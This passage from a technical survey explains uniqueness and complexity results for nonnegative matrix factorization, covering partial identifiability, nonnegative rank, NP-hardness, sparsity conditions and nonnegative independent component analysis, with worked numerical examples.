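Another common assumption is unimodality, which means that a concentration can't rise again once it has started to fall. Suppose a starting material has true concentrations 8, 2, 0, 0 at four times, and an intermediate product has 0, 1, 6, 4. Adding γ times the second profile to the first gives 8, 2+γ, 6γ, 4γ, and subtracting γ times the first spectrum from the second compensates for the change. Nonnegativity allows this if the second spectrum is large enough wherever the first is nonzero. Unimodality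 excludes values of γ just above 0.4, because the blended profile would fall and then rise again, but smaller values remain possible. Vali Zade, Neymeyr and colleagues study such constraints for chemical process data, where rotational ambiguity makes the estimated quantities less accurate.

### Certifying one atom at a time

Sometimes the data determine one atom completely even though the others can vary. Chemists had formulated a data-based uniqueness theorem for this situation, which requires examining all feasible solutions. Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, prove a restricted version that can be checked from a single exact NMF. If r is the rank of X, atom wₖ appears in every exact NMF with r atoms, up to scale, when two conditions hold:

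1. Some data point uses wₖ alone.
2. The rows of W in which wₖ is zero form a matrix of rank r − 1.

The proof starts from the fact that wₖ is a rescaled data point, so it must be a nonnegative combination of the atoms in any rival dictionary. Nonnegative terms can't cancel, so every atom with positive weight in that combination is zero wherever wₖ is zero. Each rival atom is also a linear combination of the columns of W, because r is the rank. By the second condition, the only such linear combinations that are zero wherever wₖ is zero are multiples of wₖ. The rival dictionary therefore contains a multiple of wₖ.

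With three atoms, the conditions mean that a corner of the inner polygon coincides with a corner of the outer one, so every valid triangle must have a corner there. A single zero in wₖ would not guarantee this, because it only places the point on a side of the outer polygon, and another valid triangle could have two corners on that side with the point between them.

As an example, take

X = [[1,1,1], [0,2,1], [0,1,2]]

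and the factorization XI, whose atoms are the columns of X. The first atom, (1,0,0), occurs alone in the first data point, and the last two rows of X have rank 2, so this atom is certain. The other two are not, because IX is also an exact NMF and has the atoms (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) instead. The amounts of the first atom are uncertain too. It appears only in the first data point under XI, but equally in all three under IX. Certifying an atom does not certify its row of codes.

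Transposing the theorem gives a condition for the codes. Row k of H is certain if some row of W is nonzero only for atom k and the data points that don't use atom k have codes of rank r − 1. For three substances, this means two distinct measured spectra lie on the same edge of the outer polygon, so every valid triangle must have a side along that edge.

Gillis and Rajkó also apply such results in sequence, using profiles already certified to help certify others. For instance, if every row of H except the first is certain, the first atom is certain too. In the triangle, two fixed sides determine the corner where they meet, even if no measured spectrum is near it.

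### Reporting the whole set

A program that returns only one factorization doesn't show which parts are certain. If it reported the feasible set instead, a chemist could conclude that B absorbs relatively more of the second wavelength than A, but not whether A absorbs it at all. Running the program from several random starts, much as researchers compare separately trained sparse autoencoders, reveals some of the variation but may miss the extremes. A feasible band is also not a confidence interval. Sampled solutions may cluster in one part of the band because of how the algorithm chooses them, so that part is not necessarily more probable.

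*Identifiability of degradation severities from condition-monitoring records* (BahooToroody and Abaei, 2026) applies the same reasoning to machine maintenance. The atoms are the patterns that different faults produce in a set of sensors, and the codes are the faults' severities. A fault can raise or lower a sensor reading, so only the codes must be nonnegative. Some faults are labelled, meaning that engineers have deliberately introduced them while confirming that no other fault was present. This fixes the direction of each labelled fault's atom.

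With three faults and no labels, B has nine free entries. Each label removes two of them, leaving seven, then five, then three. The last three are the scales of the three atoms, which are harmless. Requiring nonnegative severities limits the values the free entries can take but does not reduce their number.

In one of their examples, a ship's cooler may be fouled and its filter may be clogged, but only the fouling is labelled. If w₁ is the pattern for fouling, the pattern for clogging could be either w₂ or w₂ + sw₁. Switching from the first to the second changes the severity of the fouling from h₁ to h₁ − sh₂, which is the exchange between atoms seen earlier. The trend in clogging, h₂, stays the same, so an engineer can track the filter but may be unable to decide whether the cooler needs inspection. BahooToroody and Abaei consider a decision justified only if every explanation that fits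 the record leads to it. Calibrating a sensor independently narrows the range of s, and the engineer can decide about the cooler once all the remaining values lead to the same decision.

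## How hard is exact nonnegative factorization?

The chemists' methods assume that the number of substances equals the rank of X. The smallest number of atoms in an exact NMF of X is called its nonnegative rank. This is also the smallest number of nonnegative rank-one matrices that add up to X, because an atom multiplied by its row of codes is such a matrix. The nonnegative rank can be larger than the rank, so an exact NMF with as many atoms as the rank does not always exist. Even when one does, it can be very hard to find.

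The nonnegative rank is at least the ordinary rank, because every exact NMF is also an unconstrained factorization, and at most the smaller of m and n, because X = XI = IX. The two ranks are equal for matrices of rank one or two. Data of rank two lie in a wedge, and the data points on its two edges can serve as the atoms. The ranks can differ from rank three onwards, because a cone in three dimensions can have more than three extreme rays.

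### A matrix of rank 3 that needs four atoms

The matrix that Laurberg and colleagues factored in two ways is an example:

R = [[1,1,0,0], [1,0,1,0], [0,1,0,1], [0,0,1,1]].

Its rank is 3, but the positions of its zeros show that it needs four atoms. No atom can contribute to more than one of the ones at (row, column) positions (1,2), (2,1), (3,4) and (4,3). If an atom contributed to both (1,2) and (2,1), it would be positive in rows 1 and 2, and its codes would be positive in columns 1 and 2, so it would also contribute to (2,2). But that entry is zero, and nothing in an NMF can cancel the contribution. The zeros at (1,4), (1,3), (2,4), (4,1) and (3,3) rule out the other five pairs in the same way. The four ones therefore need four different atoms, and R = RI shows that four are enough.

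A set of entries like this is called a fooling set. More generally, each atom covers a rectangle of nonzero entries, which consists of every combination of certain rows and certain columns. The nonnegative rank is at least the number of rectangles needed to cover all the nonzero entries. *Combinatorial Bounds on Nonnegative Rank and Extended Formulations* (2011) treats this covering number as the number of colours needed for a certain graph, and the largest fooling set as the largest clique in that graph.

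The nonnegative rank can also exceed the rank when a matrix has no zeros. The four mixtures in the previous section, such as (7,3,7,3), formed a small square inside a larger one, with room for a triangle between them. If the mixtures are instead (4,1,4,1), (4,1,1,4), (1,4,4,1) and (1,4,1,4), the rank is still 3, but the inner square now has corners (±0.6, ±0.6) and area 1.44. A triangle around a square has at least twice the square's area, so this one would need an area of at least 2.88, but a triangle inside the outer square can cover at most half of it, which is an area of 2. No triangle fits between the squares, so the nonnegative rank is 4.

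Covering arguments can't detect this gap, because a single rectangle covers any matrix with no zeros. Fawzi and Parrilo (2012), in *Lower bounds on nonnegative rank via nonnegative nuclear norms*, give a bound that also uses the sizes of the entries. In an exact NMF of X with r atoms, let aₖ be the length of atom k times the length of its row of codes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (a₁ + … + aᵣ)² ≤ r(a₁² + … + aᵣ²). The sum a₁² + … + aᵣ² is at most the sum of the squared entries of X, because the atoms' contributions to X are nonnegative and so have nonnegative inner products with one another. If ν is the smallest possible value of a₁ + … + aᵣ over all exact NMFs of X, the nonnegative rank is therefore at least ν² divided by the sum of the squared entries of X. Computing ν is hard in general, but Fawzi and Parrilo show how to bound it from below in polynomial time.

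Nonnegative rank can be much larger than rank. Moitra (2012), in *A Singly-Exponential Time Algorithm for Computing Nonnegative Rank*, cites matrices of rank 3 whose nonnegative rank is of order √n. Small samples of the data may not reveal a high nonnegative rank. A matrix has rank at least r exactly when some r by r submatrix has rank r, but Moitra constructs 3rn by 3rn matrices with nonnegative rank at least 4r in which any set of fewer than n rows has nonnegative rank at most 3r.

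### The link to linear programs

Yannakakis connected nonnegative rank with the size of linear programs, which optimise a linear quantity over a polytope, a shape with flat sides. A polytope with many sides is sometimes the shadow of a higher-dimensional one with far fewer, which gives a smaller program. The fewest sides that a polytope with this shadow can have equals the nonnegative rank of the original polytope's slack matrix, whose entries measure how far each corner is from each side. The matrix R is the slack matrix of a square. Moitra reports that Fiorini and colleagues used this connection to prove that the travelling salesman polytope is not the shadow of any polytope with polynomially many sides.

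Even for regular polygons, whose slack matrices have rank 3, the nonnegative rank is not known in every small case. *Computing Lower Bounds on the Non-negative Rank via SAT Solvers* (2026) used a computer search to raise the lower bound for polygons with 17 to 20 sides to nine, which matches the upper bound. For 25 to 30 sides, the lower bound is nine and the upper bound is ten, as given in *Computing Lower Bounds on the Nonnegative Rank via Non-Convex Optimization Solvers* (2026).

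### What the gap does to uniqueness

The main uniqueness theorems, both for two scattered factors and for minimum-volume factorization, assume that r equals the rank of X. If the nonnegative rank is larger than the rank, no exact NMF satisfies this assumption, and either the atoms or the rows of H must be linearly dependent.

Arora and colleagues use Radon's lemma to show that when the atoms are dependent, two groups of topics with no topic in common can produce the same document, which makes its code ambiguous. For example, if the columns of R are four topics over four words, a document that uses all the words equally could combine the first and last topics or the middle two. They argue that such topics would be of little use for sorting documents, and that it is natural to require independent atoms. But the data may not contain any ambiguous documents, so the factorization could still be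 unique even with dependent atoms.

### Hard even when the ranks agree

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. Vavasis (2007), in *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization*, proved that deciding whether a matrix's nonnegative rank equals its rank is NP-hard. Shitov (2016), in *A universality theorem for nonnegative matrix factorizations*, notes that a proof that general NMF is NP-hard had existed since 1993 but had gone largely unnoticed. Vavasis's result is stronger because it covers r = rank, the case in the uniqueness theorems.

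Vavasis first restates the question geometrically, as whether there is a simplex that contains a given set of points inside a polytope and itself stays inside the polytope. The proof then encodes 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to p variables so as to satisfy q conditions, each involving three variables.

The basic component is a square with corners (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), containing the points (0,½), (1,½), (½,¼) and (½,¾). Exactly two triangles fit. One has the whole left side of the square as an edge and its third corner at (1,½), and the other is its mirror image. One triangle stands for "true" and the other for "false". Vavasis combines p such choices in 3p + q dimensions, with further constraints for the conditions, so that a simplex fits exactly when the formula has a solution. As a matrix, the single square is

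[[0,4,2,2], [4,0,2,2], [2,2,1,3], [2,2,3,1]],

which has exactly two NMFs with three atoms.

### When the number of atoms is small

In Vavasis's construction, the number of atoms grows with the formula. Most applications use few atoms, so the case where r is fixed and only the data grow is also relevant. Gillis and Glineur (2010), in *On the Geometric Interpretation of the Nonnegative Rank*, showed that for data of rank 3 one can decide in polynomial time whether three atoms are enough, by looking for a polygon nested between two others. If more atoms than the rank are allowed but they must lie in the span of the data, finding the smallest sufficient number still takes polynomial time at rank 3 but is NP-hard from rank 4 onwards.

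Arora and colleagues proved in 2011 that for every fixed r, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether an exact NMF with r atoms exists. Any exact NMF is a solution to a system of polynomial equations and inequalities. Algorithms for such systems take time exponential in the number of unknowns but polynomial in the number of constraints. Treating every entry of W and H as unknown gives r(m + n) unknowns, which is too many for these algorithms to run in polynomial time.

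If r equals the rank of X, any two exact factorizations differ only by an invertible matrix B. We can therefore start from any factorization X = W₀H₀, ignoring signs, and solve only for the entries of B and B⁻¹. This leaves 2r² unknowns however large X is, and the running time is (mn)^O(r²). If r exceeds the rank, a single B is not enough, because different data points may require different matrices. Arora and colleagues handled this case with about r²2ʳ unknowns, which gives a running time of (mn)^O(r²2ʳ). Moitra then showed that a common set of 2r² unknowns determines all these matrices, so the running time is (mn)^O(r²) in every case.

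The exponent can't improve much further. Arora and colleagues proved that an algorithm that runs in (mn)^o(r) time, where the exponent grows more slowly than r, would solve 3-SAT in subexponential time, which most researchers consider impossible.

The polynomial running time is still impractical here. *Conic-Optimization Based Algorithms for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) estimates about 7 × 10¹⁰ operations for a 4 by 4 matrix with three atoms, and 2 × 10²² for a 5 by 5 matrix with four. Because of this running time, *Heuristics for Exact Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014) uses heuristic searches even for small matrices. When the matrix is separable, the algorithms described earlier avoid the problem because they run in time polynomial in r as well.

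### As hard as any polynomial system

Vavasis's proof left open whether NMF is in NP, but several authors, including Arora and colleagues, later described it as NP-complete, which means both NP-hard and in NP. Membership in NP requires a short proof that a factorization exists. The natural candidate is the pair W and H, but nobody knew whether one could always write these down briefly.

In 2016, Shitov proved that the general exact NMF problem is equivalent to the existential theory of the reals, the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, and probably harder. If it is harder, some matrices have exact NMFs whose existence no short proof can establish.

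*A Universality Theorem for Nested Polytopes* (Dobbins, Holmsen and Miltzow, 2019) gives a geometric proof. The proof uses nested polytopes that force each atom onto a particular line segment, where its position represents a number. Data points impose constraints of the form xy = 1 or x + y + z = 5/2 on these numbers. Together, such constraints can encode any system of polynomial equations with a bounded set of solutions.

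The set of exact NMFs can therefore have the same shape as the solution set of any such system. Dobbins and colleagues give the example of a torus, the surface of a ring. A chemist can describe all the ambiguity for two substances with two intervals, but no comparably simple description covers every matrix. Neither paper proved this for r equal to the rank, where Vavasis's NP-hardness result still applies.

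### Factorizations that need irrational numbers

In 1993, Cohen and Rothblum asked whether an exact NMF of a matrix of rational numbers ever needs more atoms when the factors must also be rational. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Requires Irrationality* (Chistikov, Kiefer and colleagues, 2016) showed that it can, using a 6 by 11 matrix of rank 4 that needs five atoms if irrational numbers are allowed and six otherwise. Shitov independently found another example.

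The geometry is three-dimensional. Three of the data points lie on one face of the outer polytope and three on another, and each group needs a triangle of atoms on its own face. Two triangles have six corners, so five atoms are enough only if the triangles share a corner on the edge where the faces meet. Chistikov and colleagues chose the points so that this corner's position must satisfy quadratic constraints whose only solution involves √2. They added five more data points, close to the five atoms, to rule out atoms outside the span of the data.

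This factorization is also unique, although r is larger than the rank and the atoms are dependent. Every data point has a zero in its first or second coordinate, which rules out two of the five atoms for that point. The remaining three are independent, so the codes are unique too. The main uniqueness theorems assume that the ranks are equal, but a factorization can be unique even when they differ.

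The example shows that one can't prove NMF is in NP simply by always writing down factors whose entries are short fractions, though rounding √2 makes little difference to someone analysing measurements. Chistikov and colleagues add that no one knows whether any algorithm can compute the nonnegative rank when the entries must be fractions.

### The best approximation with two atoms

Real data rarely have an exact NMF with few atoms, so users look for the one with the smallest squared error. With one atom this is easy, because the singular value decomposition already gives nonnegative factors. *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Vandaele, 2026) proved that the problem is NP-hard with two atoms, even when all the entries are fairly small whole numbers. Colbrook had posted an AI-generated proof of NP-hardness earlier, on 11 September 2026, but after Vandaele began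 work on the problem.

Vandaele's proof encodes the problem of finding a network's largest clique, which is the largest group of points that are all connected to one another. For a network of N points, the matrix has an extra row and column with very large entries, which almost completely determine one atom. Subtracting that atom's contribution leaves 1/(N+1) for each connected pair, −N/(N+1) for each unconnected pair, and large equal values on the diagonal. The error is then smallest when the second atom is spread evenly over a largest clique, so the size of that clique can be calculated from the smallest error. Vandaele shows that adjusting the first atom doesn't change the error enough to confuse one clique size with the next.

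These proofs don't change the results for exact NMF, so an exact factorization with two atoms is still easy to find whenever one exists. They also don't rule out good approximations. If some NMF has relative error ε, the algorithm of Arora and colleagues finds one with error of order r^¼√ε, in time polynomial in m and n for fixed r and ε.

### Existence, uniqueness and search

Exact NMF raises three separate questions: whether a factorization with r atoms exists, whether it is unique, and whether an algorithm can find it. The matrix X = [[2,1],[1,2]] has an obvious exact NMF, XI, but it is not unique. The matrix of Chistikov and colleagues has a unique NMF with five atoms, but no program that works only with fractions can return it exactly.

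Knowing one factorization does not make it easy to decide whether there are others. This follows from Shitov's theorem. Let g be a polynomial in x₁, …, xₙ, and define

f = (t² + x₁² + … + xₙ²) × ((t − 1)² + g²).

f is zero when t and all the xᵢ are zero. Its only other zeros have t = 1 and g = 0. Shitov's construction turns f into a matrix whose exact NMFs, up to order and scale, correspond one to one to the zeros of f with all coordinates between 0 and 1. We know one of these NMFs in advance, and it is unique exactly when g has no zero in that range. Deciding uniqueness is therefore as hard, in general, as deciding whether a polynomial equation has no solution. The sufficiently scattered condition is a sufficient test for uniqueness, but checking it is also NP-hard.

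These results concern the worst case, and particular data sets may be much easier. They still affect how to interpret the output of an ordinary NMF program, which improves W and H step by step and may stop at a solution that is not the best. If two runs both fit the data exactly but return different dictionaries, the factorization is not unique. If one run fits worse than the other, it did not find the best solution, so the difference between their dictionaries is not evidence against uniqueness.

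## Can sparsity restore uniqueness?

When many exact NMFs fit the data, one way to choose among them is to ask for more zeros. Nonnegativity often produces some zeros as a side effect, but the user can't control how many. In 2004, Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, added such a control. For a vector x with n entries, Hoyer's measure of sparseness is

(√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖) / (√n − 1),

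where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. It equals 1 if only one entry is nonzero and 0 if all entries have the same size. The vector (1,1,0,0) scores 0.59. The user chooses a target for the atoms, for the rows of H, or for both. After each step that improves the fit, the algorithm replaces each constrained vector with the nearest nonnegative vector that meets the target.

Constraining sparseness can change the kind of atoms that NMF finds. On a set of loosely aligned face photographs, ordinary NMF returned whole faces, and Hoyer obtained parts by setting the sparseness of the atoms to 0.6 or 0.75. But on a better aligned set, where ordinary NMF already found parts, he obtained whole faces by setting the sparseness of the atoms to 0.2 or that of the codes to 0.8.

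In the earlier example of two factories, the matrix [[2,1],[1,2]] has exact NMFs with atoms (1,t) and (t,1) for every t from 0 to ½. Setting a target for the atoms' sparseness fixes t, so only one exact factorization remains. However, every target from about 0.18 to 1 is possible and each gives different factories, so the factorization is unique only because the user chose the target.

Theis, Stadlthanner and Tanaka, in *First Results on Uniqueness of Sparse Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, showed that Hoyer's replacement step has a unique solution and that the algorithm finds it, except when several vectors are equally near, as when all the entries start out equal. This result concerns one operation on one vector, so it doesn't imply that the whole factorization is unique. They also identified ambiguities in the model and gave first results on its uniqueness.

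A vector can score high on Hoyer's sparsity measure without containing any zeros. For example, (100,1,1,1) scores 0.97 out of 1. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) still uses the measure because rescaling a vector doesn't change its score, but notes that it arguably measures skewness instead of sparsity. The geometric arguments for uniqueness rely on exact zeros, which put data points on the boundary of a cone.

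### Creating zeros in the data

In 2012, Gillis proposed making the data themselves sparser before factoring them. The method subtracts from each column of X a nonnegative combination of the other columns, making the result as short as possible without letting any entry become negative. This gives X′ = XQ, where Q⁻¹ has no negative entries as long as no column of X is a multiple of another. Any exact NMF X′ = WH′ then gives an exact NMF of the original data, X = W(H′Q⁻¹). The columns of X′ span a wider cone than those of X, so fewer cones fit between that cone and the nonnegative orthant.

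In the factory example, preprocessing subtracts half of each column from the other, which leaves (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5). These lie on the axes, so the only NMF with two atoms assigns one pollutant to each factory. Assuming separability would lead to the opposite end of the range, so preprocessing recovers the true atoms only if they are the sparse ones.

Widening the cone too far can also make an exact factorization with r atoms impossible. Gillis gives an example in which the data form a small square inside a larger one. Full preprocessing expands the small square until it fills the large one, and then no triangle inside the large square can contain it. If the large square has corners (±1, ±1), the expansion must stop when the small one has corners at about (±0.41, ±0.41). At that point only eight triangles fit, instead of a continuous range. Four are rotations of one triangle and four are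 rotations of another, so no criterion that treats the four directions alike can single one out. For data of rank 3, Gillis proves that stopping at this limit leaves at most m + n solutions, provided that the fully preprocessed data have at least four corners.

Noise can prevent the subtraction. The column (0,1,1) minus the column (0,0,1) is (0,1,0), but if noise changes the second column to (0.01,0,1), subtracting any amount of it makes the first entry negative. Gillis therefore allows slightly negative entries when the data are noisy.

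### Finding the faces

We can use the zeros in the codes to identify the atoms more directly. A facet of the atoms' cone is the part generated by all but one of the atoms, so a data point whose code has a zero lies on a facet. If we can find the facets, we can recover each atom by intersecting the r − 1 facets that contain it, even if no data point is close to that atom.

Ge and Zou (2015), in *Intersecting Faces*, call a face filled if some data point lies in its interior, meaning the point uses all of that face's atoms and no others. A factorization is subset-separable if each atom is the only one shared by some group of filled faces. For example, if one document mixes only topics 1 and 2, and another mixes only topics 2 and 3, the two faces they fill share only topic 2. Separability is the special case in which each atom is a filled face by itself.

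Subset-separability means that for any two atoms, some data point uses the first without the second. This is the earlier condition that no code row's support contains another's. It is necessary for uniqueness but not sufficient, as the example of three dots at the midpoints of a triangle's sides showed.

Ge and Zou rule out such cases by requiring more points. The points on each chosen face must span it, and at least one must lie inside the convex hull of the others. The remaining data must also be in general position, so that no other subspace contains unusually many points. Under these conditions, their Face-Intersect algorithm finds the atoms in polynomial time. It writes each data point as a weighted average of other data points. If a point lies on a face, so does every point with positive weight in its average, because nonnegative codes can't cancel. The algorithm collects the subspaces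 spanned by the positively weighted points in each average, discards those with too few nearby points, and intersects the rest.

Ge and Zou call the resulting factorization unique, but it is unique only among factorizations that meet their conditions. A larger triangle can still contain all the data if the orthant has room for it. Their guarantee also covers small amounts of noise, with an error in the atoms proportional to the noise. In simulations with five atoms in ten dimensions, Face-Intersect recovered the atoms more accurately than an anchor-word algorithm and an ordinary NMF program when the noise was low. The three methods were about equally accurate once the noise reached about 12.5 percent of the size of the data.

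### Counting points on each facet

Abdolali and Gillis (2020), in *Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization*, replace general position with a condition on the number of data points on each facet. They assume that the codes sum to one, so the data lie in the convex hull of the atoms. For some number s ≥ d, where d is the rank of X, each facet of the atoms' hull must contain at least s distinct data points that span it, and every other facet of the data's convex hull must contain fewer than s.

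If the data points on a facet of the atoms' hull span that facet, it is also a facet of the data's hull. The facets of the atoms' hull are therefore exactly the facets of the data's hull that contain at least s points, and their intersections determine the atoms uniquely. The atoms can have entries of either sign and can be linearly dependent, like the corners of a square in the plane, as long as none lies in the hull of the others.

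With three atoms, this means three dots on each side of the triangle. For the earlier hexagon with a = 0.6, minimum-volume factorization selects a rotated triangle instead of the true one. Adding the midpoint of each side of the true triangle puts three dots on each of those sides and leaves two on each of the hexagon's other sides. The hull doesn't change, so the smallest triangle is still the wrong one, but counting dots identifies the right one. Conversely, with the original six dots and a = 0.75, minimising the volume finds the true triangle, but each of the hexagon's six sides contains two dots, so the count is tied.

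Checking every facet of the data's hull can take exponential time. Abdolali and Gillis therefore search for one facet at a time, using optimisation to find the hyperplane that has the most data points near it and all the data, except outliers, on one side. Each new search must avoid the facets already found. In tests without noise and with d up to 30, the solver usually found the best facet within 100 seconds, although proving that it was the best could take over an hour. The method tolerated more noise than its competitors on synthetic data and performed about as well as the best of them on two large satellite or aerial images. They left proving a guarantee under noise as an open problem.

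### Codes of either sign

Sparsity can identify a dictionary even without nonnegativity. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018) assumes r linearly independent atoms and codes with at most k nonzero entries of either sign, where k < r. A zero in a code still means that the data point lies in the hyperplane spanned by the other r − 1 atoms. But the point can now be anywhere in that hyperplane, and other data points can lie on both sides of it. The hyperplane is no longer at the edge of the data, so it can be recognised only by the number of points it contains.

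Any dictionary that fits gives r hyperplanes, and each data point must lie on at least r − k of them. Suppose one true hyperplane contains N data points, any r − 1 of which are linearly independent. Could a rival dictionary avoid using this hyperplane? Each of its hyperplanes would meet the true one in a space of dimension r − 2, and so contain at most r − 2 of the N points. Together, the r rival hyperplanes could then account for at most r(r − 2) appearances, while the points need N(r − k). The rival must therefore use the true hyperplane whenever

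N ≥ ⌊r(r−2)/(r−k)⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If every true hyperplane has this many points, the dictionary is unique up to order and scale.

Since one data point can count towards r − k hyperplanes, the total number of points needed is of order r³/(r − k)². With 100 atoms (r = 100) and at most ten in use at a time (k = 10), each hyperplane needs 109 points, and the total is at least 122. An earlier condition by Aharon and colleagues required 11 points for every possible set of ten atoms, or about 190 trillion points.

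When k = r − 1, the bound can't be improved for a single hyperplane. Cohen and Gillis take two random dictionaries and place r − 2 points on each intersection between a hyperplane of one and a hyperplane of the other. Both dictionaries then fit all r²(r − 2) points. With three atoms, these are the nine points where three lines cross three others. The example also refutes an earlier claim by Georgiev and colleagues that r points per hyperplane are always enough.

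### Seven data points

A small example shows nonnegativity and sparsity working together. Let the atoms be (2,1,1), (1,2,1) and (1,1,2), and let the data be the six orderings of (3,4,5) together with (3,3,2). Each data point is a positive combination of two atoms. For instance, (5,4,3) is twice the first atom plus the second, and (3,3,2) is the sum of the first two.

All the data are positive, so there are infinitely many NMFs with three atoms. The table compares the true dictionary with three others that also reproduce the data exactly.

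| Dictionary | Most atoms used by one data point | Negative codes |
|---|---|---|
| (2,1,1), (1,2,1), (1,1,2) | 2 | No |
| (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1) | 3 | No |
| (5,5,2), (5,2,5), (2,5,5) | 3 | No |
| (7,2,3), (2,7,3), (11,11,14) | 2 | Yes |

The third dictionary is the rotated triangle from the hexagon example. It uses two atoms for each ordering of (3,4,5), so only the seventh data point rules it out. The fourth dictionary uses at most two atoms for every point, but it needs a negative coefficient for (4,3,5), which equals 0.4(11,11,14) − 0.2(2,7,3).

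If codes must be nonnegative and use at most two atoms, only the true dictionary remains. In the triangle picture, every dot must lie on the boundary of the triangle. The three dots for (5,4,3), (3,3,2) and (4,5,3) lie on one line. A line that doesn't run along a side of a triangle meets the boundary at most twice, so one side must run along this line. The other two sides must cover the remaining four dots, two each, with all the data on one side of each line, and only the true sides do this.

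Cohen and Gillis note that with three atoms, nonnegativity reduces the number of points that identify a line from four to three. Once we know one line, fewer points identify the others. Their sequential version of the theorem guarantees uniqueness for signed codes with nine points: four on the first line, three more on the second and two more on the third. In this example, nonnegative codes need only seven.

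### Where nonnegativity saves data

The argument about three dots on a line extends to any number of independent atoms. Suppose every code is nonnegative and has at least one zero. Suppose also that each true facet contains r − 1 linearly independent data points and another data point p that is a combination of them with positive weights.

In any alternative factorization that satisfies the same constraints, the code of p has a zero for some atom. Because r is the rank of X, the alternative code of p combines the alternative codes of the other r − 1 points with the same positive weights that express p in terms of those points. None of those codes has a negative entry, so they must all be zero for that atom too. All r points therefore lie on one facet of the alternative factorization, which spans the same hyperplane as the true facet. Repeating this argument for every facet matches all the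 atoms.

When codes are nonnegative, r suitably placed points per facet are enough to guarantee uniqueness, compared with (r − 1)² per hyperplane for signed codes with as few as one zero each. With 100 atoms, that is 100 points instead of 9,801. The guarantee for signed codes falls below 200 points per hyperplane only if at least half the entries of each code are zero.

This reduction almost disappears when signed codes are very sparse. Every facet needs at least r − 1 points to span it, because with fewer it could tilt slightly and still contain them all. With 100 atoms, that minimum is 99, and signed codes that use at most ten atoms need only 109. The larger reductions also apply to guarantees that must hold even for unlucky arrangements of points. Cohen and Gillis point out that with three atoms and randomly placed points, three signed points per line are usually enough, because the coincidences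 that allow a second dictionary have probability zero.

When the atoms may have either sign, nonnegative codes alone would allow larger cones. Requiring zeros in the codes rules these out because it keeps the data on the cone's boundary. Nonnegativity then makes each facet easier to recognise, because all the data must lie on one side of it. These arguments involve only r hyperplanes because the atoms are independent, but an overcomplete dictionary can generate far more.

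## Can statistical independence replace the geometric conditions?

Separability, the sufficiently scattered condition and the facet counts all concern where the codes lie. Independent component analysis (ICA) instead assumes that the entries of a code are statistically independent, meaning that the amount of one atom in a data point gives no information about the amounts of the others. Engineers use ICA to separate mixed signals, such as several people talking at once, and call each row of H a source.

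Nonnegative ICA also requires the sources to be nonnegative. The atoms can still have negative entries, so this is semi-NMF with independent codes. An atom can therefore represent a shadow, which darkens part of an image (Pehlevan, Mohan and Chklovskii, 2017, *Blind nonnegative source separation using biological neural networks*).

### From any matrix to a rotation

Write a data point as x = Wh, where h is a random code, and scale the atoms so that every source has variance one. Independent sources are uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix of h is the identity I. The first step, called whitening, is to find a matrix F for which z = Fx also has covariance I. This requires only the covariance matrix of the data. Since z = FWh,

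I = (FW) I (FW)ᵀ = (FW)(FW)ᵀ.

FW is therefore an orthogonal matrix, which is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Whitening makes the atoms perpendicular and of unit length, so their cone becomes a rotated copy of the nonnegative orthant, and only the rotation remains to be found. For ten sources, this reduces the unknowns from the 100 entries of the matrix B to 45 angles. The atoms must be linearly independent, so the method doesn't apply to overcomplete dictionaries.

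Whitening usually begins by subtracting the mean from the data, but Pehlevan and colleagues note that nonnegative ICA must keep the mean, because subtracting it would hide where zero is for each source.

### Plumbley's theorem

A source s is well-grounded if P(s < δ) > 0 for every δ > 0, meaning that it can take values arbitrarily close to zero. Plumbley (2002) proved in *Conditions for nonnegative independent component analysis* that if h is a vector of independent, nonnegative, well-grounded sources and Q is an orthogonal matrix, then Qh is nonnegative with probability one only if Q is a permutation matrix. Any rotation that makes the whitened data nonnegative therefore recovers the sources, up to order.

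The proof looks for data points that would reveal a wrong rotation.

1. Suppose Q has no negative entry. Its rows are perpendicular, and nonnegative products add up to zero only if each of them is zero, so no two rows are nonzero in the same column. With r rows and r columns, each row has just one nonzero entry. Since every row has length one, that entry is 1, and Q is a permutation.
2. Any other Q therefore has a negative entry, say −q in row i and column j. Since source j has variance one, it exceeds some c > 0 with positive probability.
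3. Suppose source j exceeds c while all the others are below δ. The positive entries in row i add up to at most √r, so output i is less than −qc + √r δ. This is negative if δ is small enough.
4. Because the sources are independent, the probability of this event is the product of the separate probabilities, all of which are positive.

Independence matters only in the last step, where it guarantees that some data points use almost only atom j. Independent, well-grounded sources are therefore nearly separable if there are enough data. Whitening then excludes the larger cones that nonnegative codes alone would allow.

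The number of samples needed may be enormous. If ten sources are uniform on [0,1], the chance that a particular one is above ½ while the other nine are below 0.1 is 5 in ten billion. But most wrong rotations can be detected with far fewer samples. If a rotation mixes only two sources, the signs of the outputs depend only on those two, so the other eight can take any values.

### Two uniform sources

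Let h₁ and h₂ be independent and uniform on [0,1], so the codes fill a square. Both have the same variance, so whitening changes the size of the square and may turn it, but doesn't distort it. If the result is still off by a small angle φ, the outputs are proportional to

y₁ = h₁ cos φ + h₂ sin φ and y₂ = h₂ cos φ − h₁ sin φ.

For positive φ, y₁ is never negative, but y₂ is negative whenever h₂ < h₁ tan φ. These codes form a thin triangle along the bottom edge of the square, where the second source is nearly absent. With φ = 5°, for example, the code (0.9, 0.05) gives a negative y₂. For negative φ, y₁ is negative for codes near the left edge.

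The triangle has area ½ tan φ, so a 5-degree error makes 4.4 percent of the points negative, and a 1-degree error makes 0.9 percent negative. About 340 data points are enough for a 95 percent chance of detecting a 1-degree error.

If the sources were uniform on [½, 1½], they would not be well-grounded. The square would not touch either axis, so rotating it by up to 18 degrees in either direction would leave all the outputs nonnegative.

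### Uncorrelated but not independent

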